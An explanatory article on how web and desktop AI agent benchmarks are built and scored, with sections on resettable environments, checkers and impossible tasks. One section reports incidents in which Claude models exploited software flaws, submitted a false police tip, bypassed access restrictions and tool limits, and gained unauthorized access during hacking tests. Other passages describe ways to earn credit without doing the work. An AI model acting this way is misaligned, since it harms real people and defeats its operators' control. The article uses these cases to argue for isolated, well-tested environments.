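# Evaluating web and desktop AI agents: environments, success checks, partial credit and remaining headroom

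## What a web or desktop agent benchmark consists of

A computer-use agent is an AI system that does tasks by operating a browser or desktop, using clicks, keystrokes and sometimes code. Most pair a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model a view of the screen and a set of tools, then carries out the actions the model outputs. A benchmark for these agents is a fixed collection of computer tasks, such as posting on a forum or correcting a spreadsheet. Each task comes with working software for the agent to use and a way to check afterwards whether the agent achieved the goal. Researchers use benchmarks to compare agents and track progress, and companies quote the results when they release new agents.

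### The four parts of a task

A task has an environment, an initial state, an instruction and a checker. The environment is the websites, applications, files and accounts in which the agent acts. The initial state is the condition of that environment when the task begins, including which windows are open and who is logged in. The instruction gives the goal in ordinary language, usually without the steps. The checker is a program that inspects the environment or the agent's answer to determine whether the agent completed all or part of the task.

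Papers use different names for the same parts. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026), a platform for measuring how fast agents work, calls the checker a "verifier". *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) calls it an "evaluator" and calls the instruction an "intent". Other names for the checker include "reward function" and "evaluation script". In the desktop benchmark *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), each task has one configuration file that specifies the stored machine state to restore, the files to download, the programs to open and the function that grades the outcome.

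The initial state is rarely a blank desktop. Xie and colleagues start many tasks in the middle of someone's work, with documents already open, because that is when people tend to ask for help. A task may also depend on past activity. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes a shopping account with more than 35 orders over two years, so that the agent can find the answer to a question like "When was the last time I bought shampoo".

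### One task from reset to verdict

In one short WebArena task, the agent has to post a question asking whether one needs a car in New York City. The environment is a private, working discussion forum in the style of Reddit, with 95 subforums and more than 127,000 posts. Before the run, the operator restores the site from a stored image to remove anything the previous agent left behind. A saved cookie logs the agent in.

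The harness then sends the model the instruction, the current page's address, the list of open tabs and a description of the page. A typical agent would open the subforum named "nyc", press the button for a new post, fill in the text and submit it. After each action, the harness returns the current state of the page. When the agent concludes that the task is finished, it issues a stop action. Zhou and colleagues also ended a run after 30 steps, or earlier if the agent kept repeating one action on an unchanged page or produced three invalid actions in a row.

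The checker then finds the address of the newest post, opens that page and extracts the text. The agent passes if the address belongs to the nyc subforum and the text contains the words "a car in NYC". The result doesn't depend on which buttons the agent pressed or how long it took, but an agent that posted the same question without that phrase would fail.

### Observations and actions

Zhou et al. and Xie et al. both describe this back-and-forth as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. At step *t*, the environment is in a state *s*ₜ, which includes everything on the machine, such as files, databases and hidden windows. The agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ, such as a picture of the screen, and chooses an action *a*ₜ. A transition function T: S × A → S maps the state and action to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁,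 which determines the next observation. In OSWorld, the checker is the reward function, and it assigns the run a number between 0 and 1 at the end.

Partial observability matters most in practice. An agent may save a file to the wrong folder and see nothing wrong on the screen, while the checker, which can read the disk, finds the intended folder empty.

The loop in OSWorld stops when the agent declares DONE or FAIL, or when it uses up its step budget, the number of turns it may take. Thirty of the 369 OSWorld tasks are impossible by design, for instance because the user asks for a feature that the software does not have, and the agent earns credit on these by declaring FAIL. WebArena also has impossible tasks, for which the expected answer is "N/A".

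Observations come in a few forms. A screenshot contains the pixels a person would see. It works for any program with a visible window, but the agent has to locate the buttons itself. On the web, the harness can instead supply the page's HTML, the code from which the browser draws it. The browser holds that code as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. HTML makes every element explicit, but it is very long. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a truck-rental page whose 423 elements came to 186,490 tokens of text (the word fragments a language model processes), compared with 1,445 tokens for a screenshot of the same page.

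Browsers and operating systems produce an accessibility tree for screen readers and other assistive software. It lists the displayed elements with their role (button, link, checkbox), text and state, such as ticked or unticked. For web pages it is much more compact than the full DOM. The tree for a whole desktop can still be very large, and Xie and colleagues had to filter it heavily before a model could take it in. Its quality also depends on whether an application's developers labelled their buttons properly. Some harnesses combine text input with a screenshot by drawing numbered boxes on the image, a technique called Set-of-Marks.

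The form of the observation affects how the agent can act. In WebArena, every element in the accessibility tree has a number, so the agent chooses from a list. If the description contains "[1582] Add to Cart", the agent can press that button by writing `click [1582]`. An agent that works from a screenshot has to give a point on the screen, as in `click(300, 540)`, and a small error in the coordinates can make it click the wrong control. Keystrokes are simpler because the agent only has to name the text to type or the key combination to press.

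Code is the third kind of action, and it overlaps with the other two. OSWorld agents write their mouse and keyboard commands in Python, so they can put a click inside a loop and repeat it fifty times in a single turn. In TheAgentCompany, the agent has a Linux terminal and a code editor as well as a browser, so it can do part of the work without using a graphical interface. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a narrower setup as standard practice in 2026, where the agent receives screenshots and responds with keyboard and mouse actions.

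### From matching steps to judging results

Early test environments such as MiniWoB++ graded agents by outcome, but on small synthetic pages that resembled few real websites. To build the more realistic *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers carry out more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, and recorded every action with a snapshot of the page.

Mind2Web tests an agent on stored web pages and a human worker's recorded actions, so the agent never operates a website itself. At each step, the agent receives the instruction, the stored page and the worker's previous actions, and predicts the next action: which element to use, and whether to click it, type into it or select an option. A step counts as correct if both the element and the operation match the recording, and the whole task counts only if every step is correct. Because the history always comes from the worker,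 an agent's mistake at one step doesn't carry over to the next, and the agent never has to notice or repair it.

Most computer tasks have more than one solution, which is a problem for step matching, where an agent's actions are compared with a recorded worker's. In one OSWorld task, a user wants to delete any tracking data that Amazon has saved in Chrome. One agent might go through the settings menu to the privacy page, search the stored site data for Amazon and delete the entries. Another might type the address of the site-data page into the address bar and delete them there. If the recorded worker used the menu, step matching fails the second agent at its first action, even though both solutions are correct. The OSWorld checker instead retrieves the browser's cookies from the machine and tests whether Amazon's are gone, so both agents pass.

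An agent can follow the recorded path and still be marked wrong. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which describes an agent trained on records of real office workflows, reports that the agent habitually clicked on a text field before typing into it, while the correct action in Mind2Web was to type immediately. The agent also sometimes picked an element nested inside the recorded one that did exactly the same thing, and the grader marked it wrong. Deng and colleagues had merged some equivalent elements to limit this problem, and they acknowledged that correct alternative paths would still count as failures.

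An agent that reproduces every recorded step has completed the task, so *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) treats the share of fully matched tasks as a lower bound on true success. But this bound can underestimate some agents more than others, and so rank them in the wrong order. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a step has two valid actions, only one of them recorded, and a third action that ruins the task. One agent picks the recorded action with probability 0.2 and the other valid action with probability 0.7, so it succeeds 90% of the time but gets a matching score of 0.2. A second agent picks the recorded action with probability 0.4 and the other valid action with probability 0.1, so its matching score is twice as high but it succeeds only half the time. Training an agent to raise its matching score could therefore make it worse at completing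 tasks.

Zheng and colleagues ran agents on Mind2Web's stored pages and then on live websites, and the results differed noticeably. They judged the live results the better guide to what an agent can do, because there was often more than one workable plan.

WebArena and OSWorld made execution-based grading the norm on realistic software. This means grading agents by the actual effect of their actions rather than by how closely those actions match a recorded sequence. When the task is a question, the result graded is the text of the answer. In TheAgentCompany, some checks also use the trajectory, the step-by-step record of the run, to establish, for example, that the agent visited a certain page.

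Checking the result takes more work than matching steps, because real software has to be kept running for every test and someone has to write the checks. Writing them took Xie and colleagues about two hours per task. This extra work is a large part of why some benchmarks still match steps. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), for example, grades phone agents against reference trajectories, one static screenshot at a time. Checking only the result also leaves out how the agent got there. *DetourBench* (2026) compares an agent's route with the smallest number of actions needed to do the task. When the researchers removed one sentence that pointed agents to a useful page, even the runs that still succeeded took longer routes, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

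### Full completion and partial score

Benchmarks with longer tasks usually split each task into checkpoints, which are separately scored conditions such as "the form has the right amount" or "the manager received the file". Full completion counts a task only if the agent meets every checkpoint. Partial score gives credit for the share of checkpoints met, though the exact formula differs between benchmarks.

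Short tasks can be scored without partial credit, but it is useful for longer ones. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. An all-or-nothing score gives zero both to an agent that achieved nothing and to one that did nearly everything but skipped a last verification. The benchmark therefore reports both an all-or-nothing score and a partial score based on checkpoints. It applies the checkpoints to the final state in no fixed order, so different valid routes can earn the same credit.

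### Four settings

Benchmarks also differ in where the agent acts. WebArena is the standard example of a benchmark that uses self-hosted websites. Its researchers run their own copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's administration pages, filled with data from real counterparts. They control everything on these sites and can restore them at will. Full replicas of modern websites are hard to build, so a benchmark can include only a few, which limits variety.

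Some benchmarks test agents on live, public websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 such sites. This is the most realistic setting, but researchers have almost no control over it. Prices and pages change, so many tasks have no fixed right answer for a program to look up. People must grade the runs instead, or a model judge, which is a language model that examines the record of each run. Xue and colleagues rechecked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference steps. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that websites' defences against bots, such as CAPTCHAs, interfere with automated testing and will probably get stricter.

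Desktop benchmarks extend testing from the browser to the whole computer. OSWorld runs a complete operating system, mainly Ubuntu Linux, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose state the operator can save and restore. Its tasks involve office documents, email, image editing, media playback and the file system, and about a quarter require several applications. The *OSWorld* project page lists a repaired version from July 2025, OSWorld-Verified, which most recent comparisons use.

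A benchmark can also simulate an organization and the people who work there. TheAgentCompany models a small software firm with its own code repository, file store, project tracker and chat system. Its 175 tasks come from software engineering, project management, finance and similar work. Some tasks require information that only colleagues can provide, so the agent has to message the right one. A language model plays each colleague, using a written profile.

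These settings can overlap. OSWorld 2.0 gives an agent on a virtual desktop access to 31 self-hosted web services, including email, banking and team chat. It also includes a simulated user who can answer questions, and new messages arrive while the agent is working. Papers also differ in what they mean by "offline". Xue and colleagues use it for stored pages like those of Mind2Web, which the agent cannot explore. *WebRetriever* (2026) and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) apply it to self-hosted sites as well, where the agent can click on anything and the site responds.

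## Building environments that can be reset and rerun

A self-hosted website or a virtual desktop takes far more work to build than a list of tasks on public websites. Its main advantage is that the operator can restore it to its exact starting state. Agents send messages, delete files and place orders as they work, and the operator has to undo these changes before the next task starts. Other research groups also need to recreate the same initial state months later, on different hardware. Otherwise they can't tell whether a new agent's higher score comes from the agent or from an easier starting point.

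### Producing an identical start

Resettable websites usually run in containers. Zhou and colleagues distribute WebArena's sites as containers for Docker, a program for packaging and running software. Each container starts from an image, a read-only package with the website's code, the libraries it needs and a database of users, products or posts. While the site runs, changes go into a temporary layer on top of the image. Deleting the container deletes that layer, and a new container from the same image restores the original site. WebArena includes scripts for resetting its sites.

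The data in the image needs as much care as the code. Zhou and colleagues imported samples of real data from the sites they imitated. They also created a user profile for each platform, because what a website shows depends on the user's role, permissions and history. With the profile stored in the image, every agent logs in as the same shopper with the same past orders.

Desktop agents may change system settings, install programs or restart the computer, so desktop benchmarks generally use a virtual machine. The operator saves a snapshot, a copy of the machine's disk and sometimes its memory. Reverting to the snapshot discards all later changes. OSWorld runs each task's set-up code after reverting.

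On a benchmark with both a desktop and self-hosted websites, one run goes roughly like this:

1. Start a fresh virtual machine from a stored image, or revert an existing one to its snapshot.
2. Start the websites from their images and load the accounts, messages and records for the task.
3. Copy the task's files to the machine and log the browser in.
4. Open the documents and windows that the user is supposed to have been working in, and wait for them to load.
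5. Let the agent work, then run the checker while the machine is still in its final state.
6. Save the trajectory, then discard the machine and the containers.

The wait in step 4 is easy to get wrong. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a post by the group that maintains OSWorld, describes a task in which the user wants a screenshot copied to the cursor's position in a document. The set-up code opened the document in the word processor LibreOffice Writer and pressed the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to move the cursor to the ninth line. If Writer was still loading, the key presses could fail to reach the document, and the agent would start with the cursor in the wrong place even though the snapshot was the same every time.

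### What an incomplete reset leaves behind

Zhou and colleagues wrote WebArena's 812 tasks from 241 templates, which are instructions with blanks to fill in, so many tasks use the same pages and accounts. If an operator skipped the reset, changes made by one agent could affect the next agent's result. In the New York car task, the checker opens the newest post on the forum and looks for certain words. If the previous agent's post were still there, the next agent could pass without posting anything. This would be a false pass, meaning that the checker accepts an incorrect or unearned result. Another task asks the agent to delete the reviews written by a scammer named Yoke. If an earlier agent had already deleted them, a checker that only looked for their absence would also pass an agent that did nothing.

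Changes left over from earlier runs can also make an agent fail. One WebArena instruction is to create a Reddit account identical to the user's GitLab account. On a second attempt without a reset, the username would already be taken. If an agent bought shampoo during an earlier task, the correct answer to "When was the last time I bought shampoo" would change. The checker would then produce a false failure by rejecting the correct answer of an agent that read the order history properly.

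An agent can also leave changes outside the websites, such as saved logins in the browser, files in the downloads folder or a full disk. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that noticed its machine had only about 398 MB of free space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio files for a mixing task, which filled the disk. If a benchmark reused that machine without restoring it, the next agent might be unable to save its work.

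Errors of this kind depend on task order, so shuffling the tasks could change an agent's score even if the agent behaved identically. Running tasks in parallel causes the same problem if two agents share a website, because each can see and overwrite the other's changes. Every parallel run therefore needs its own copy of anything an agent can change.

### TheAgentCompany's simulated firm

TheAgentCompany applies these methods to a whole workplace. Xu and colleagues give the agent a Docker container as its work computer. The container protects the rest of the host machine from whatever the agent does. From there the agent can reach the company's internal websites, which run on four open-source programs:

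- GitLab holds the company's code and its technical wiki pages.
- OwnCloud stores and shares files, and staff can edit documents in it together.
- Plane tracks issues, short work cycles called sprints, and product plans.
- RocketChat is the company's internal messaging system.

Xu and colleagues filled these sites with data from real software projects and material that co-authors with experience in the relevant jobs prepared by hand. The operator can reset all four sites to this data, and each task has its own code to prepare the environment and clean up afterwards. Other benchmarks of office work, such as WorkArena and CRMArena, depend on platforms hosted by outside companies. Xu and colleagues avoided such platforms so that comparisons between agents would stay valid over time.

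TheAgentCompany used US labour statistics to choose its setting. It multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by their median salary to estimate the total value of the work, then excluded jobs that involve a lot of physical labour, such as nursing. A software company suited the remaining occupations because it employs managers and finance staff as well as developers.

The simulated colleagues answer on RocketChat and run on Sotopia, a platform for creating such characters. Each profile gives a name, role, responsibilities and projects. Sarah Johnson, for instance, is the chief technology officer and has access to all the technical channels. In one finance task, the agent has to work out that it should ask David Wong, the finance director, about some ambiguous questions. By default, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays every colleague.

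A container can't fully restore colleagues simulated by a language model. Each colleague's profile is the same in every run, but the model may word its answer differently or leave out a detail, so two agents that ask the same question may learn different things. The model also runs on its provider's servers, so once the provider retires it, nobody can rerun the original environment exactly.

### OSWorld 2.0's services, users and interruptions

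OSWorld 2.0 has 31 self-hosted services, including email, banking, team chat, and portals for insurance claims, visa applications and conference management. The developers built their own versions because public websites change their layout, block automated visitors and accumulate a history that nobody can reproduce.

Data has to be consistent across the services in an environment. In one task, the agent files an expense claim in an old reimbursement portal. The rules are in a PDF that is already open, the receipts are in the email inbox, the travel charges are in the bank account, and some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier report. Annotators build each task around one user profile so that names, dates, amounts and past messages match across all of them. An accidental mismatch would be unfair to careful agents, because an agent could sensibly stop to ask about a wrong date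 and the checker wouldn't account for it.

The expense task contains a deliberate mismatch that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask before it submits the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user. It answers only from a set of facts written for the task, because a simulated user could give away the solution if it knew all of it, or contradict the files if it improvised. Six of the 108 tasks test whether the agent asks the user when it should.

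Ten tasks change while the agent is working. The environment can deliver a new email or chat message, for instance one that alters what the user may claim, and the agent has to notice it and revise what it has already done. If the message arrives after a fixed number of minutes, a slow agent receives it earlier in its work than a fast one. Benchmark designers can avoid this difference by sending the message after a particular action, such as opening the claim form.

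Another six tasks involve screens that keep changing, such as a booking page with a moving pop-up. The facts of the task stay the same, but a button may have moved since the agent's last screenshot.

The environment isn't completely closed, because agents can still browse the open web incidentally. OSWorld 2.0 sent all web traffic through a residential proxy, a relay that makes requests appear to come from a home internet connection.

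A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself, then drew on online discussions and their own work for realistic assignments. A second annotator reviewed every draft. The team also interviewed professionals, which produced good ideas but was expensive. Questionnaires were quick to send out, but few answers led to usable tasks. Language models generated plenty of tasks, but these often had unrealistic files or strung together unrelated operations.

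Each finished task then went through three rounds of checks. A coding agent wrote tests for the scoring code, two people independently completed the task, and several leading agents attempted it. The developers examined the agents' trajectories for unexpected solutions. They also looked for ways to earn credit without doing the work, such as editing browser storage or project files directly. In one example, the user wants the shortest walking route, but the checker examines only the points along the way, so an agent could get credit for a driving route. The team revised tasks when these checks found disagreements and removed any that remained impossible or ambiguous.

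### How OSWorld became OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld 2.0 uses self-hosted services because of problems with the original OSWorld. Before releasing the original in April 2024, its developers spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users reported about 300 problems. Several reports can concern the same task, so this doesn't mean that 300 of the 369 tasks were broken. A team of roughly ten people spent about two months on repairs, and XLANG Lab released the result as OSWorld-Verified on July 28, 2025.

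The problems fell into six groups:

| Type of problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Websites changed | Speedtest.net removed the option to export results as a CSV file | Checkers test the page address where possible, instead of the page's HTML; a label marks tasks likely to change |
| Websites blocked access | Budget.com introduced a CAPTCHA, and NBA.com blocked some regions | Proxies, fixed network addresses, or a similar site (Ticketek replaced SeatGeek) |
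| Dates expired | A booking task lost its available dates | Booking periods of more than eight months instead of four, and better handling of relative dates |
| Instructions were ambiguous | In the image editor GIMP, "resize" could apply to the image or to one layer | More exact wording, or several accepted answers |
| Checkers were too strict or faulty | A checker rejected a spreadsheet formula that was different but equivalent | Tolerance for harmless differences in format, colour or units |
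| Machines were unstable | LibreOffice took a minute to open the first time | Set-up code that waits for files to open, smaller system images, and a full set of fonts |

Careful checking before release could have caught some of these problems, such as the ambiguous instructions, but not a CAPTCHA that a website added a year later. Solutions that nobody thought of fall between these two cases. The developers had labelled one task impossible because VS Code has no built-in way to make the requested change to its background, but agents found extensions that could do it.

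XLANG Lab usually fixed faulty tasks by changing only the checker. It rewrote instructions only when necessary, to keep new scores as close as possible to old ones. For example, one task asks the agent to join two CSV files but doesn't mention their header rows. The repaired checker accepts any reasonable way of handling the headers.

OSWorld originally ran on researchers' own computers using VMware, a commercial program for virtual machines. This was slow and used much of the computer's capacity, and VMware became harder to download after Broadcom bought it. In the summer of 2024, the developers added the option of running the virtual machines with QEMU, an open-source alternative, inside Docker containers. A single server could then run eight or even sixteen environments at once. For OSWorld-Verified, they moved to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, where up to 50 machines can run simultaneously.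 A full test that had taken more than ten hours now takes minutes.

Giving each agent its own desktop on a parallel machine avoids shared state, but hardware can still affect the result. XLANG Lab observed that scores depended partly on machine speed, and had to adjust the pauses between actions for different types of cloud machine. New cloud machines also loaded parts of their disk only when a program first needed them, which explains why LibreOffice started slowly. Cutting the system image from 50 GB to 25 GB and adjusting the disk speed helped.

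OSWorld used to store its starting files and reference answers on Google Drive, which caused failures because Google Drive temporarily blocked everyone from downloading them when too many people requested them. The team moved the files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets.

After the repair, some OSWorld tasks still use live websites, and the controlled pages meant to replace them were still in progress in July 2025.

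### The live web against self-hosted sites

Live websites are more realistic and varied than self-hosted copies, and they stay current. An agent that does well on a 2023 copy of a shopping site may struggle with the checkout page of a real one today.

Zhou and colleagues decided against live sites because CAPTCHAs, unpredictable content changes and configuration changes would make it hard to compare systems fairly over time. OSWorld's repair log supports their reasoning. If a car-rental site changes its pages between two tests, the agent tested second may score lower even if it is better. Researchers can find the cause by reading the trajectories, but few readers of a leaderboard will do that.

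CAPTCHAs also make failures harder to interpret. Site owners use them to keep programs out, so an agent that stops and reports the CAPTCHA has arguably done the right thing. It still scores zero if the task is to book a car. A proxy avoids some of the blocks, but then the benchmark measures what the agent can do on a connection its users may not have.

The most serious objection to the live web is that nobody can reset it. If an agent submits a form on a public website, someone may read it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, reports several cases in which the company's Claude models did things on real systems that they shouldn't have done. They fall into four categories:

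- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

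Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. It filled in the site's form and indicated that it might know something about a case. The website's records show the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned about it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. On a self-hosted copy of the form, the same action would have harmed nobody, and the next reset would have erased it.

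Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Many benchmarks could inadvertently reward this, because a checker that tests only the outcome gives full credit to an agent that gets past a restriction and none to one that stops there.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension is to last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026). Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

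An environment that is supposed to be offline also needs testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute enabled internet access on purpose, which it no longer does as standard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs. These were hacking exercises with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they are poor evidence of how often an agent doing office work would cause harm. But they show why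 operators should block outside connections at the network level and test the block before a run, rather than rely on the model's instructions.

Live websites are easiest to justify for tasks that only require reading, such as finding a public timetable, although an agent may still try to do more than read. Tasks that involve purchases, messages or official forms belong on self-hosted sites. XLANG Lab reached a similar view after its repairs. Among the things it would do differently, it lists building more controlled environments for tasks that outside changes can break.

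### What to publish for a rerun

To repeat a test, another group needs the system image, including the operating system, fonts and settings, and the exact application versions, with automatic updates turned off. In OSWorld, the addresses of Chrome's settings pages changed over time, which can break both a task's set-up and its checker. For self-hosted websites, the release should include container images with the seeded data.

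The task files include the instructions, the agent's starting documents, the reference answers and the setup code. The checkers belong in the same release, because a group that downloads the tasks in March and the checkers in June may combine an old instruction with a rule written for a new one. If a language model plays a colleague or a user, or grades part of the result, the release should name its exact version and include its prompt. The release should also record the type of machine and the pauses between actions, because these caused so much trouble in OSWorld.

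All of this should carry a single version number, which changes whenever any part changes. OSWorld 2.0 did this for its published results, which all come from release v2026.06.24. For OSWorld-Verified, XLANG Lab published a detailed log of its fixes but put the repaired tasks in the same online location as the old ones. Someone who followed a link from a 2024 paper after July 2025 would therefore have downloaded a different test from the one in the paper. Keeping old releases available under their own numbers prevents this.

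Private changes are harder to control. XLANG Lab found that many groups fixed problems in their own copies without reporting them, and that some changed tasks to get higher scores. The lab now offers to run agents on its own cloud platform and lists those results as verified.

For tasks on live websites, a version number identifies the instruction and the checker but not the page's content at the time, so evaluators should publish the run date with the score.

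## Checking success by running code on the final state

When an agent stops, it leaves behind a changed environment and, for some tasks, a written answer. The checker uses these to determine whether the agent succeeded. To write a checker, a benchmark designer has to find where the software stores the relevant facts, then decide which of them count as success and how much variation to accept.

### WebArena's checks on answers and pages

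WebArena has three kinds of task. The agent must answer a question in information-seeking tasks, reach a certain page in site-navigation tasks, and change something, such as a post or an account setting, in content and configuration tasks.

For a question, the checker compares the agent's answer with a stored reference answer. Two annotators worked out each reference answer independently, and a third decided if they disagreed. Zhou and colleagues use three comparison functions:

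- `exact_match` passes only an answer identical to the reference. It suits questions with one standard answer, such as which customer has the most cancellations ("Samantha Jones").
- `must_include` passes any answer that contains the reference text. One task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number, so the answer has to contain both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", in any wording.
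- `fuzzy_match` asks a language model, originally a 2023 version of GPT-4, whether the answer means the same as the reference. It suits answers that people write in many ways, such as "2h58min", "2 hour 58 minutes" and "2:58".

Each function has a weakness. `exact_match` would reject "The customer is Samantha Jones", although the answer is right. `must_include` would accept it, but it ignores everything else in the answer, so an agent that listed every customer with every email address would pass the Sean Miller task. `fuzzy_match` handles unusual wording best, but its result can change with the model and the prompt. This set-up can change considerably. *Surfer 2*, a 2025 paper about a computer-use agent, reports WebArena results that rest partly on a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges. A borderline answer could pass under one set-up and fail under the other, and both scores would still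 be called WebArena scores.

For navigation and change tasks, the checker runs a short program on the website. A locator first retrieves the relevant content through a database query, a call to the website's API or a line of JavaScript that picks an element from a page. The program then applies `exact_match` or `must_include` to that content. The New York car task uses one locator for the newest post's address and another for its text.

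A checker for a navigation task often needs only the address of the page where the agent stopped. In one GitLab task, the user wants to see the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to them. The checker requires the exact address of the list filtered by the username "byteblaze". An exact comparison would fail an agent that reached the same list at an address with a harmless extra setting, such as a sort order.

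### OSWorld's getters and metrics

Desktop programs store their data in many places and formats. Xie and colleagues therefore split each OSWorld check into a getter, which retrieves something from the machine, and a metric, which compares it with the target. The task's configuration file names both and supplies their settings, so tasks can share functions. The 369 tasks use 134 evaluation functions.

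After the agent stops, the check runs in three steps:

1. Post-processing makes the result readable, for example by saving a file, bringing a window to the front or reopening an application.
2. The getter copies the file, setting or other data from the virtual machine to the host computer. Another getter may download a reference file.
3. The metric compares them and returns the score.

Post-processing matters because an application may hold changes in memory until someone saves them. If the checker saves the document before checking it, an agent that made the right edits doesn't fail for leaving the file unsaved.

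What the getter reads depends on the application:

| Application | Where the getter looks |
|---|---|
| LibreOffice (office documents) | The saved file, including the raw XML inside it for details that standard code libraries don't cover |
| Chrome | Cookies, open pages and their HTML, mainly through Playwright, a program for controlling browsers |
| Thunderbird (email) | Files in the user's profile folder, including account details that a separate tool decrypts |
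| VS Code (code editor) | The settings file, or a purpose-built extension that reports the editor's internal state |
| VLC (media player) | Configuration and output files, and the player's built-in web interface |
| GIMP (image editor) | The finished image, or GIMP's configuration files |

Some results exist only on the screen. If the user wants help composing an email, for instance, there is no sent message to inspect, so the getter reads the open window's text from the accessibility tree.

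Other tasks ask for facts that change, such as how many citations a paper has. For these, the getter looks up the current value on the web when the check runs. This keeps the reference answer up to date but makes the check depend on the website's layout. The research group Epoch AI, which reviewed OSWorld's tasks, gives the example of a TripAdvisor hotel search whose checker finds parts of the page by their exact position in the HTML. A redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass.

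### One spreadsheet task worked through

In one OSWorld task, a spreadsheet is open in LibreOffice Calc, and the user wants every blank cell in the 120-cell range B1:E30 to take the value of the cell above it. If B4 contains "North" and B5 and B6 are blank, all three should contain "North" at the end, because B6 takes its value from B5 after B5 has been filled.

A typical OSWorld-style check would save the spreadsheet, copy it to the host and compare it with a reference copy that a person had filled in correctly. For each cell *c* in the range, it would test whether

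value_result(*c*) = value_reference(*c*)

and return 1 only if this held for all 120 cells. Here is how it would treat several agents:

- **Correct result.** One agent selects the blank cells through Calc's menus, fills them and saves the file. All 120 values match, so it passes.
- **Acceptable variant.** Another agent edits the file with a Python script and never touches Calc's menus. The values are the same, so it passes too. Epoch AI notes that OSWorld does not penalize this route.
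- **Near miss.** A third agent also writes a script, but the script looks up every value in the original sheet. It copies "North" from B4 into B5, then copies the original, empty B5 into B6. In a screenshot of a nearly full table, one blank cell is easy to overlook, but the comparison finds it and the agent fails.

When the second agent edits the file directly, Calc may still have the old version open. If post-processing then saves the open window, it could overwrite the agent's correct work and spoil the check.

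An agent might also enter the formula `=B4` in B5 instead of the word "North". The sheet would look the same, but a metric that compares stored contents would reject the formula, while one that compares calculated values would accept it. The instruction arguably allows either entry. XLANG Lab had to repair an OSWorld checker that rejected an equivalent formula.

The designer also has to decide how much of the sheet to compare. If the metric reads only B1:E30, an agent that filled the range correctly but deleted column F would pass. Comparing the whole sheet would catch the deletion.

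Vague instructions make it harder to choose the right tolerance. In another Calc task, the spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user wants to zoom out "a little bit". The checker requires only that the zoom level has gone down, and Epoch AI found that an agent could pass by zooming out to an unreadable 10%. The checker for a car-rental task is too strict. It requires 12 p.m. for both pickup and return, although the instruction gives only the dates.

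### Tasks that cannot be done

The impossible tasks in both benchmarks test whether an agent recognizes when it should stop. In one WebArena task, for example, the agent must look for the shop's contact number, which the website doesn't provide.

These checks test only what the agent declares. An agent that has established that GIMP lacks a feature gets the same credit as one that couldn't find the right menu. A check for FAIL alone would also pass an agent that damaged the user's image before giving up.

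Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible, so an agent could score 8.1% by immediately choosing FAIL on every task. In the original 2024 tests, the best agent that worked from screenshots alone scored 5.80%. The share of impossible tasks is higher for some applications, including GIMP (10 of 26) and VS Code (5 of 23). Xie and colleagues report these two applications together as a "professional" group, on which always choosing FAIL would score 30.6%, compared with 26.53% for the best agent they tested. Agents now score far above these levels overall, but the impossible tasks can still distort comparisons between applications.

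The instructions given to the agent affect these tasks as well. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 on WebArena with and without a hint to stop if it believed a task was impossible:

| | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks passed | 77.78% | 44.44% |
| Possible tasks passed | 8.63% | 13.02% |
| All tasks passed | 11.70% | 14.41% |

With the hint, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the possible tasks impossible. It gained credit on one group and lost it on the other, so the better prompt depended on how many impossible tasks the benchmark contained. The published rates imply about 36 out of 812, or 4.4%. If *p* is the share of impossible tasks, the two prompts would have tied when

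8.63(1 − *p*) + 77.78*p* = 13.02(1 − *p*) + 44.44*p*

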